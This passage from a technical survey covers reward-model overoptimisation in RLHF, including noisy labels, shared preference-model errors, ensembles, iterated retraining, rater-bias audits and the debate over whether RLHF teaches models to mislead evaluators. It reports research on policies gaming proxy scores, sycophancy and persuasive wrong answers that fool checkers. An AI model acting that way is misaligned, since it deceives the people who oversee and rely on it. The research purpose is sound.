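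AlpacaFarm uses commercial language models such as GPT-4 as simulated annotators. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used it to compare three sources of labels for answers from LLaMA 7B, an open model:

- Human crowdworkers.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators, with different models and prompts, whose labels the researchers also flipped 25% of the time.
- A single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the human majority about as often as another human did but was far more consistent.

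With both the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall. A developer who relied on that simulation would greatly overestimate how long optimisation can safely continue with people. In a further test, flipped labels alone seemed enough to bring the decline back, though the decline was strongest with both flipped labels and varied annotators.

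This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the labels, because Dubois and colleagues changed the judge too. They judged the policy trained on GPT-4's labels by GPT-4's own preferences. In a separate test, they kept the judge fixed by asking people to compare each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The base policy won 44% of the time. The win rate was 43% after PPO on the noisy pool's labels, 50% after PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels, and 55% after PPO on human labels. The cleaner simulated labels therefore still produced a better policy, although the two simulations differed in the preferences they simulated as well as in noise.

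Gao and colleagues found plenty of overoptimisation even with perfectly clean labels, though they included very small proxy models and optimised very hard. Noisy labels seem to make the true score peak earlier, at levels of optimisation that ordinary training reaches.

### Errors that preference models share

Without a gold model, developers can still check one preference model against another. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They optimised the policy against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two scores rose together at first, but then the second lagged behind. Lambert puts this separation at about 150,000 training samples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for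 LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger preference models in this experiment were substantially more robust.

The second model reveals private errors, which depend on the comparisons the first model happened to see, but not errors that both models share. Bai and colleagues call their test inconclusive for this reason. Suppose that in the best-of-16 example from the previous section, true quality has variance 1 and the error has a shared part and a private part, each with variance 0.5. All three are independent and normally distributed. The winner's score and true quality are still about 2.5 and 1.25 above average. A second preference model, with the same shared error but its own private one, scores the winner at about 1.9. The gap between the two models' scores is about 0.6, or about half of the real overestimate.

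How early the gap appears also depends on the data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) applied the split test to best-of-N on two public sets of human preferences. On HH-RLHF, a set of assistant dialogues released by Bai and colleagues, the two preference models diverged only slightly and at higher values of N. On SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, they began to diverge at about N = 4. Both models in each pair used the same list of text features, so any fault in that list would affect both.

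Different random seeds can separate the sources further. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of web text each saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 preference models per task and size. These models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

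The preference models differed much more on optimised answers. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining with the selecting model scored its picks higher than other models did. Preference models built on the same pretrained model therefore share errors from pretraining, even if they were trained on separate comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the split test of 2022 may have understated overoptimisation for this reason.

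Coste and colleagues found a similar result when they varied only the fine-tuning seed. The preference model with the worst validation loss showed no overoptimisation under best-of-N, while others with lower losses did. Accuracy on ordinary held-out answers is therefore a poor guide to which preference models will avoid overoptimisation.

### What ensembles can remove

If private errors differ from model to model, combining several preference models should cancel some of them. In the example above, averaging five models cuts the variance of the private error from 0.5 to 0.1, and the true quality of the best-of-16 answer rises from 1.25 to about 1.40. Averaging more models could raise it to at most 1.44, because the shared error remains. Without the shared error, the limit would be 1.77.

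Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five preference models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-N, all three methods improved the final gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimisation, while the plain mean still overoptimised on noisy labels. Under PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline in the gold score. A single preference model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which removed much of its improvement.

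Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human comparisons. Ensembles of preference models with different pretraining seeds did best. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-N with these ensembles beat the base policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single preference model. But the judge in this test was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons. When they instead used PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons, they found more overoptimisation under PPO.

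They also found habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. After PPO against the ensemble, or against any one of three of its five members, about half of the answers were lists. Rater bias is an unlikely explanation because the labels show no overall preference for lists, although raters could have liked them on particular kinds of prompt. More probably, all the preference models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Errors that preference models share can apparently come from fitting as well as from raters, so agreement between the models doesn't prove that they reflect what raters wanted.

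### Retraining on fresh comparisons

In iterated RLHF, developers keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the preference model. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict how much this would gain. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each new proxy follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gold score is k·(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)), or

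R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds increases the gold score by β·d·log k. If each round stops at its own peak, k rounds multiply the best gold score by k. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for large enough k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million, and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. In each round, the gold model labelled 1,000 additional comparisons between answers from the latest policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

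In the first round, the gold score fell below the base policy's level beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even there, as long as the researchers restarted the policy from the base policy each time. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, but these could reflect both fresh answers and more data, since the last proxy had four times as much data as the first. Training each proxy on only the newest 1,000 comparisons worked less well but still clearly beat the first round, so fresh answers help even when the amount of data stays the same. The first round may also have been unusually bad, since 1,000 comparisons is fewer than the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment needed to begin learning.

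Restarting from the base policy mattered a great deal. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, one bad round harmed the later ones. The average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, although the same way of collecting data worked well with restarts. They attribute this to a loss of variety, because after long optimisation the policy gives so few different answers that there is little for a better proxy to rank. The prediction that k rounds multiply the gain assumes this kind of continuation, but the experiment isn't quite a fair test of the formula, because every round ran for 6,000 PPO steps and the first had already gone well past its peak.

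A behaviour can therefore persist in a policy after the preference-model error that caused it has been corrected. If a developer finds an unwanted behaviour after several rounds and finds no fault in the current preference model, she has not ruled out the earlier ones as the cause. She would need to start again from the base policy, optimise it against the current preference model, and see whether the behaviour returns.

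### Where the gold model stops being the truth

The gold model is itself a preference model and makes errors. Gao and colleagues give one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes that let water in and damage the road, which is wrong but had a gold score of 0.55, so the change counts as an improvement in the experiment.

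Such errors matter most when they are systematic. The AlpacaFarm gold model was trained on human comparisons, and Dubois and colleagues report that their crowdworkers preferred longer answers. If the gold model learned this preference, a policy that pads its answers would gain on both the gold and proxy scores, and the curves would not reveal the problem. Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both used this gold model, so their results would have the same problem. The gold model can also misjudge unusual answers for the same reason that proxies do. After several hundred nats of optimisation, its scores are also extrapolations, and it is uncertain how closely they track human judgement.

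Real raters are also less consistent than the gold model, which gives the same answer the same score every time. Among the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers, a single label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time. Randomly flipping labels can imitate this inconsistency but not its causes, such as fatigue or being fooled by a confident mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that their set-up leaves out this source of overoptimisation. A gold-score experiment can therefore measure the damage from fitting error under optimisation, but not the damage from rater bias, which it excludes by design.

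## How can preferences be tested for bias before a policy is trained?

To measure rater bias, researchers have to examine real comparisons. Before training any policy, they can analyse the labels that raters have already given, or write new pairs of answers and show them to the preference model, to people, or to both.

### Which features predict the winner?

Analysing existing labels is cheapest. Researchers describe each pair by the differences between its answers, such as how many more words A has than B, or whether A agrees with the user and B does not. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the winner from these differences:

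P(A beats B) = σ(w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between A and B on one feature, and each w is the weight that best fits the labels. w₀ absorbs any tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a readable list of features in place of the preference model. A positive weight on length means that longer answers win more often than the other listed features would predict. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this method and found that answers matching a user's views are more likely to win.

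A regression can only find features that somebody thought to list. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, avoided this limit by prompting language models to propose principles that would explain the labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with a different method. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each input from a few active features. It learned 32 features per dataset, about four of them active for a typical pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs with large values and described how the answers differed. Another model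 applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the results correlated with the feature's values. They then regressed the label on each feature separately, controlling for the difference in length.

They applied this to seven public datasets and found that raters' preferences differ between datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points, and so does expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question. Jokes raise the win rate on Reddit but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, which gives the preference model contradictory labels.

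The features also affect preference models. Movva and colleagues trained one on the LMArena votes, and it picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of the pairs with refusals raised its accuracy to 46.2%.

But a regression can miss a bias. The 32 features achieve about two-thirds of a trained preference model's improvement over guessing, so the labels contain predictable patterns that the features don't capture. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness, so their method is poorly suited to finding a preference for confident mistakes. No method can find a preference on a feature that never differs within a pair, and which features vary depends on the dataset. In PRISM, which samples answers from 21 different models,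 the answers to a prompt differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, they differ more in content.

### When features go together

The weights also describe correlations, which can be misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters apparently disliked answers that went off topic. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centre or left. A preference model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to questions about it, which would be an error in fitting the model.

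A made-up dataset shows how large the distortion can be. Each of 1,000 pairs contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The user is right in 800 of them. The raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time and don't care about agreement. Agreeing answers still win 74% of the comparisons, so a regression on agreement alone gives agreement a weight of about 1.05, about twice the gap of 0.5 in the Great Wall example.

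Adding correctness as a second feature brings the weight on agreement down to zero. But this requires checking which answers are correct and having enough pairs in which the user is wrong. With only 20 such pairs, the estimated weight on agreement could easily be off by 0.7 in either direction. If there are none, the agreeing answer is always the correct one, so a regression cannot separate the effects of the two features.

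Controlling for more features can hide real preferences. If raters like thorough answers and thoroughness takes more words, holding length constant hides part of that preference. Some evidence suggests that the discovered features reflect raters' real reasons. In 5,000 pairs where raters had explained their choice, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

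### Pairs that differ in one feature

Researchers can break the correlations by writing the pairs themselves. They take an answer, change one feature, and see how the preference model's score changes. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may also fix a clumsy phrase or drop a detail. A protocol called RATE deals with this by rewriting the answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. Researchers then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so that both answers contain the rewriter's unintended changes.

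Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to study five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature, taking those for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and for vagueness they used technical questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote all the answers. They scored the pairs with four open preference models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork collection.

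On average, these models gave the longer version the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, and the more structured version in 89.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this percentage the skew. It measures how often the version with more of a feature scores higher, but not by how much, so it can give a different result from the reward gap Δ, which Shapira and colleagues measured for sycophancy. Anyone with the scores can calculate both.

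RATE also does not guarantee that only one feature changes. In one published example, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should do at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. In another, the vague answer is also a series of points with headings. The preference models nearly always favour structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be due to the headings.

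### Putting the same pairs to people

A skew of 89.5% could be justified, because lists may be easier to read. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had three people judge each of the same pairs and took the majority verdict. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because those questions needed expertise, and crowdworkers judged the rest.

| Feature added | Preference models favour it | People favour it |
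|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The preference models overvalue length and jargon by about 26 percentage points each, and vagueness by a large margin. If the people in the study are like the raters who produced the training labels, these gaps are fitting error. People like structure as much as the models do, so a developer who thinks lists should not count would have to call that preference rater bias.

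For sycophancy, the preference models were no worse than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. If a developer uses such a judge to label comparisons, its preference for sycophantic answers becomes rater bias. But the test questions mostly asked about opinions, so the result may not apply to agreeing with a false claim about the Great Wall.

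The comparison's weak point is that the crowdworkers did not label the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Perhaps these raters liked jargon more than the crowdworkers did, which would be rater bias. Or perhaps the answers with jargon were better in other ways, and the preference models wrongly learned to reward the jargon itself, which would be fitting error. Bharadwaj and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, arguing that the models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data. Researchers would need to show the rewritten pairs to the original raters to settle the question.

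The choice of raters also matters. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although the average rater strongly prefers lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This figure is harder to interpret because the majorities are unreliable. Agreement on a pair counts as 1 if all three raters chose the same answer and 2/3 if only two did, so random choices would average 75%. The raters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so even a faultless preference model would often contradict the majority on those features. Agreement on jargon was only slightly higher, at 77.3%. The percentages in the table are more trustworthy because they average over about 90 pairs. The gap for length is roughly calculated to be more than three times its standard error.

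### Do labels depend on the rater's condition?

All these tests treat each rater's preferences as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preferences shift with the rater's condition. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm, on low pay and with little support, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical advice.

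If a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability of choosing it rises by f·δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a pair of answers that would have split raters evenly splits them 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting one. A preference model that fits this split scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher, and optimisation with β = 0.25 then multiplies the odds of that answer by about 1.6.

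Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Checking agreement between raters might not reveal it either, because raters who work under the same conditions may shift together. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

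Nobody has measured any of this in preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers as illustrations, and they acknowledge that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They predict that the preference for unconditional comfort grows with a rater's cumulative exposure to distressing material, but only the companies have the records needed to test this. Those records would need careful handling, because the prompts may change over time along with the raters. A cleaner test would be to show raters the same pairs at random points in their working week and see whether their choices shift.

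### Why a clean audit can mislead

Even a thorough audit usually tests raters on ordinary answers, but optimisation can produce answers that the same raters judge much less accurately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this by having people check a model's work before and after RLHF.

The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, the model writes a Python program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

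The policies were 7-billion-parameter models trained with PPO. For QuALITY, the score came from one of two preference models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. For APPS, the score was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise. This rule was modelled on how the evaluators worked, since they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with an evaluator's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

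| Task and score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. Carelessness doesn't explain the rise, because evaluators on APPS spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

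This result requires both rater bias and an optimisation effect. The evaluators' way of checking programs did not get worse. The base policy's faulty programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, so a few simple tests were a reasonable check on them. Some of the trained policy's faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and a few simple tests are a poor check on these.

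The earlier covariance formula also applies to wrong answers alone, with evaluators' approval as the behaviour. Optimisation increases the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve only if the score tends to be higher for the ones that fool them. A score based only on correctness is the same for every wrong answer, so the ideal solution keeps the original mix of convincing and unconvincing mistakes.

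Wen and colleagues tested that last case by repeating their study on 160 of its questions, with policies trained on true correctness. More answers were correct, and approval of wrong ones rose much less than in the original study. This suggests that the score was a necessary part of the cause and that their PPO code worked.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that bugs may explain much of the original paper's result. In the QuALITY experiments, the preference models never saw the passage during PPO, so they could not reward correctness. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 88.6% of the shortened training passages lacked enough information to answer the question, so the policy could learn to sound right without learning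 to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before it answered, and changed the preference model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so the new model or the new prompts must have made some difference too. That doesn't quite support their view that the missing text alone caused the original failure.

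Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They say that many companies shorten long inputs to save computing power, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. Hiding the passage is a fair way to model a weak rater, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard RLHF and did not mention the missing passages.

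The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for APPS, where roughly a third of the prompts were cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if the truncation explained most of the effect there, and they did not repeat the human study. Whatever made the trained policies persuasive, evaluators from the same pool, under the same time limit, approved 41% of one set of wrong answers and 65% of another. An audit on the first set would have badly underestimated the evaluators' error rate on the second.

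Developers can include optimised answers in an audit without training a policy by running best-of-N against the preference model at several values of N. Their usual raters judge the highest-scoring answers, and experts with no time limit check the same ones. If the usual raters approve a growing share of wrong answers as N rises, selecting by score favours mistakes that they miss. This test will not find persuasive answers that the base policy almost never writes, which PPO could still learn to produce.

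## What changes when the preference model is replaced and the optimiser is kept?

An audit can find a bias in a preference model, but it doesn't measure how much of a trained policy's behaviour comes from that bias. Researchers can measure this with the comparison described earlier, retraining with a corrected score and changing nothing else. A third run, with a score that doesn't depend on the answer, such as a coin toss, makes the comparison more informative.

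Suppose a base policy agrees with users' false claims 20% of the time. Training with the original score raises this to 55%, compared with 30% for the corrected score and 22% for coin tosses. The 25-point difference between the original and corrected scores is the effect of the bias at this optimisation strength. Sharma and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sycophancy, using a "non-sycophantic" preference model as the corrected score.

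The coin-toss run tests whether the optimiser itself shifts the rate. A coin toss gives every answer the same expected score, so by the covariance result the ideal policy is the base policy. If the rate moves in the same direction across several random seeds, the training algorithm must have moved it. If it rises with some seeds and falls with others, the policy is probably drifting. Best-of-N doesn't need this control, because picking one of N answers by coin toss gives the same distribution as drawing a single answer.

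The rise from 20% to 30% with the corrected score may be partly an artefact, or the correction may be incomplete. The base policy's best answers may also happen to agree with the user, in which case even a perfect score would raise the rate.

The runs also need the same effective optimisation strength. With PPO, this depends on the spread of the scores, which can change when the preference model is replaced. GRPO usually avoids most of this problem because it divides each score by the spread among answers to the same prompt.

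### When the better answers are also the biased ones

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied what happens when an unwanted habit is correlated with quality in the base policy's answers. They built a policy from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" whether or not the topic called for it, using the keyword as a stand-in for any unwanted habit. They repeated the experiment with nine other habits, including brand promotion, sexist propaganda and talk of self-preservation, and best-of-N amplified all nine.

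GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom answers formed a comparison. GPT-4.1 did not favour the keyword "AI" itself. Given pairs with similar content, it chose the answer without the keyword 79.4% of the time. Even so, the keyword appeared in the winning answer alone in 41.2% of the comparisons and in the losing answer alone in 0.1%. Twenty crowdworkers who labelled 1,000 prompts produced a similar split, 36.1% to 1.3%.

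The preference model trained on GPT-4.1's comparisons scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content, even though GPT-4.1 itself preferred the version without the keyword. This fitting error arose because the keyword was correlated with quality in the comparisons drawn from the base policy.

In one version of the experiment, the link between keyword and quality held for all kinds of prompt. Best-of-N then made the keyword almost universal:

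| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the keyword | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Highest possible rate | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | >99.9% |

The second row shows what would happen if every answer with the keyword outscored every answer without it, assuming the same base rate on all prompts. Under the same assumption, the best-of-2 result implies that a random answer with the keyword outscores a random answer without it about 90% of the time.

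These figures alone don't separate the sources, because the preference model had learned to reward the keyword as well as quality. Hahm and colleagues therefore replaced the preference model in their main set-up, where the link was strong only on some prompts and best-of-16 with the original preference model had raised the keyword rate from 20% to 60%. They used four public preference models that had not been trained on the policy's comparisons. On matched pairs, all four usually scored the answer without the keyword higher, but the keyword rate still rose under best-of-N with each of them.

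| Preference model | Keyword version wins on matched pairs | Score gap on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's comparisons | 76.9% | 2.2 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | 2.0 |
| SARM | 13.8% | about 2 |
| URM | 12.9% | 2.0 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 1.3 |

The last column is the mean score of keyword answers minus the mean score of the others, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Optimisation responds to this gap, which is nearly as large for three of the outside models as for the biased one. The matched-pair audits in the previous section would correctly find no keyword bias in any of the four outside models. These models gave high scores to good answers, and good answers contained the keyword more often.

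The size of the effect depends on how strongly the keyword is linked to answer quality. When a policy's keyword answers were only slightly better than its others, best-of-16 raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the rate did not rise. A slight advantage has such a large effect partly because comparisons don't record how much better the winner was. When keyword answers were slightly better, the keyword appeared only in the winner in 22.6% of comparisons and only in the loser in 0.7%. With no real difference in quality, the figures were 5.7% and 9.2%.

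The reverse swap keeps the biased preference data and changes the policy. Hahm and colleagues trained preference models on the comparisons from the engineered policy, then used them to run PPO on ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. A biased preference model can therefore increase keyword use in an ordinary policy, though the effect is much smaller.

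These experiments nearly fill a two-by-two design:

| | Preference model likes the keyword | Preference model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword linked to quality in the policy | 20% → 60% with best-of-16 | Rises under all four models |
| No engineered link | 10.0% → 21.4% and 11.0% → 15.0% with PPO | 15.6% → 13.4% and 17.6% → 14.8% from best-of-4 to best-of-16 |

Subtracting one cell from another would be a mistake because the rows use different models and the lower left cell uses a different optimiser. The lower row also has weaknesses. The check that the ordinary policies had no link between keyword and quality starts at N = 4, where the rates are already above the 10.0% and 11.0% at which the PPO runs began. Unless the two tests used different prompts or sampling settings, going from one sample to four had already raised the rate under a preference model that scores the keyword lower.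 Llama's 4-point rise is only about twice its standard error if the test used 500 prompts, like the paper's main evaluation. There is also no PPO run against an unbiased score on the same policies, so the optimiser itself could have caused some of the rise in either model.

The upper row is stronger evidence. It shows that the base policy is a source of bias that developers can't remove by correcting the score alone. Hahm and colleagues tried three preference models designed to resist this kind of accidental pattern. Two of them, InfoRM and RRM, held the keyword rate under PPO to at most 59% and 67%, but the trained policies beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, WARM, the policy won over 90% of the time, but nearly every answer contained the keyword. Five rounds of iterated RLHF eventually suppressed the keyword too, but quality then improved more slowly.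 As with a base policy that almost never corrects users, developers would need to change the base policy so that it writes more good answers without the keyword.

The researchers built the link between keyword and quality into the policy, so the experiment can't show how common such links are. In the main set-up, GPT-4.1 gave the keyword answers an average rank of 1.7 out of 4, against 2.6 for the others, a wide gap for a feature with no inherent connection to quality. Hahm and colleagues call it an open question whether the effect arises in ordinary training. Weaker natural versions seem plausible. Casper and colleagues' example of a model that sounds confident mostly when it is right has the same structure.

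### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A corrected score can also produce new problems, which makes the comparison with the original score harder to read. An example with two features shows how. Suppose that length and confident wording each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the base policy's answers, and that their correlation is −0.4 because longer answers contain more hedges. The preference model's score is 0.5 × length + 0.2 × confidence. If the features are normally distributed, optimisation at η = 1 shifts the mean of each feature by its covariance with the score:

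length: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42

confidence: 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0

The reward for length happens to cancel the reward for confidence. If developers remove the length term, mean confidence rises by 0.2 and mean length falls by 0.08, even though the score's weight on confidence hasn't changed. Anyone who compares the two runs will see a confidence problem replace a length problem.

A stable average length also does not prove that the score is free of length bias. If the developers had reduced the weight on length from 0.5 to 0.08, the score would still have favoured longer answers, but mean length would not have changed during training, because 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.

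Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in the length-penalty experiment described earlier, in which answers became shorter, more confident and less accurate. They trained four policies with different seeds at each of three penalties, including zero. The heaviest penalty also made confidence less informative. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly either.

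They attribute the loss of accuracy to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. That fits the data, but shorter answers may also be less accurate for a simpler reason, such as leaving out useful reasoning. Training with only the length penalty, and no preference model, would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell as far in that run, the preference model's bias towards confidence would explain little of the loss.

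Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of a corrected preference model on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They hold the preference model, the correction and the audited answers fixed and vary only the base policy. With one base policy, the correction improves quality and affects no other unwanted feature. With others, it improves quality but strengthens another bias, strengthens another bias without improving quality, or lowers quality by removing something useful.

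In the two-feature example, the effect of removing the length term depends on the base policy. If the correlation between length and confidence in the base policy's answers is +0.4 instead of −0.4, the original score raises mean length by 0.58 and mean confidence by 0.4. Removing the length term cuts these increases to 0.08 and 0.2, so the same edit now reduces both biases. An audit on answers from some other model would not show which correlation the base policy has.

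To distinguish these outcomes, researchers can optimise one policy against the original score and another against the corrected score, then compare the two on true quality and every other suspect feature. Lamparth and colleagues say that best-of-N or a short training run is enough in practice, and they recommend using two unrelated base policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This comparison can only rule out a shift onto features that the researchers measured.

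Published corrections have failed such tests. One method estimates how the score varies with length across a pool of answers, then subtracts that trend. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five preference models, the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, three of them with a larger length bias than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and accuracy under best-of-N fell by 3.6 points for one of them. These biases did not show in the pooled correlation because it also counts score differences between prompts, which are meaningless for these models.

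Some evidence also links length and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although Lamparth and colleagues found no measurable effect of this kind in their own training runs.

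A survey of 30 published works on correcting preference bias found none that had measured enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. Counting the new tests, five of the works show quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others report better quality after optimisation but leave out possible side effects, and the remaining 13 don't measure the optimised policy's true quality.

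### Scores that carry no information

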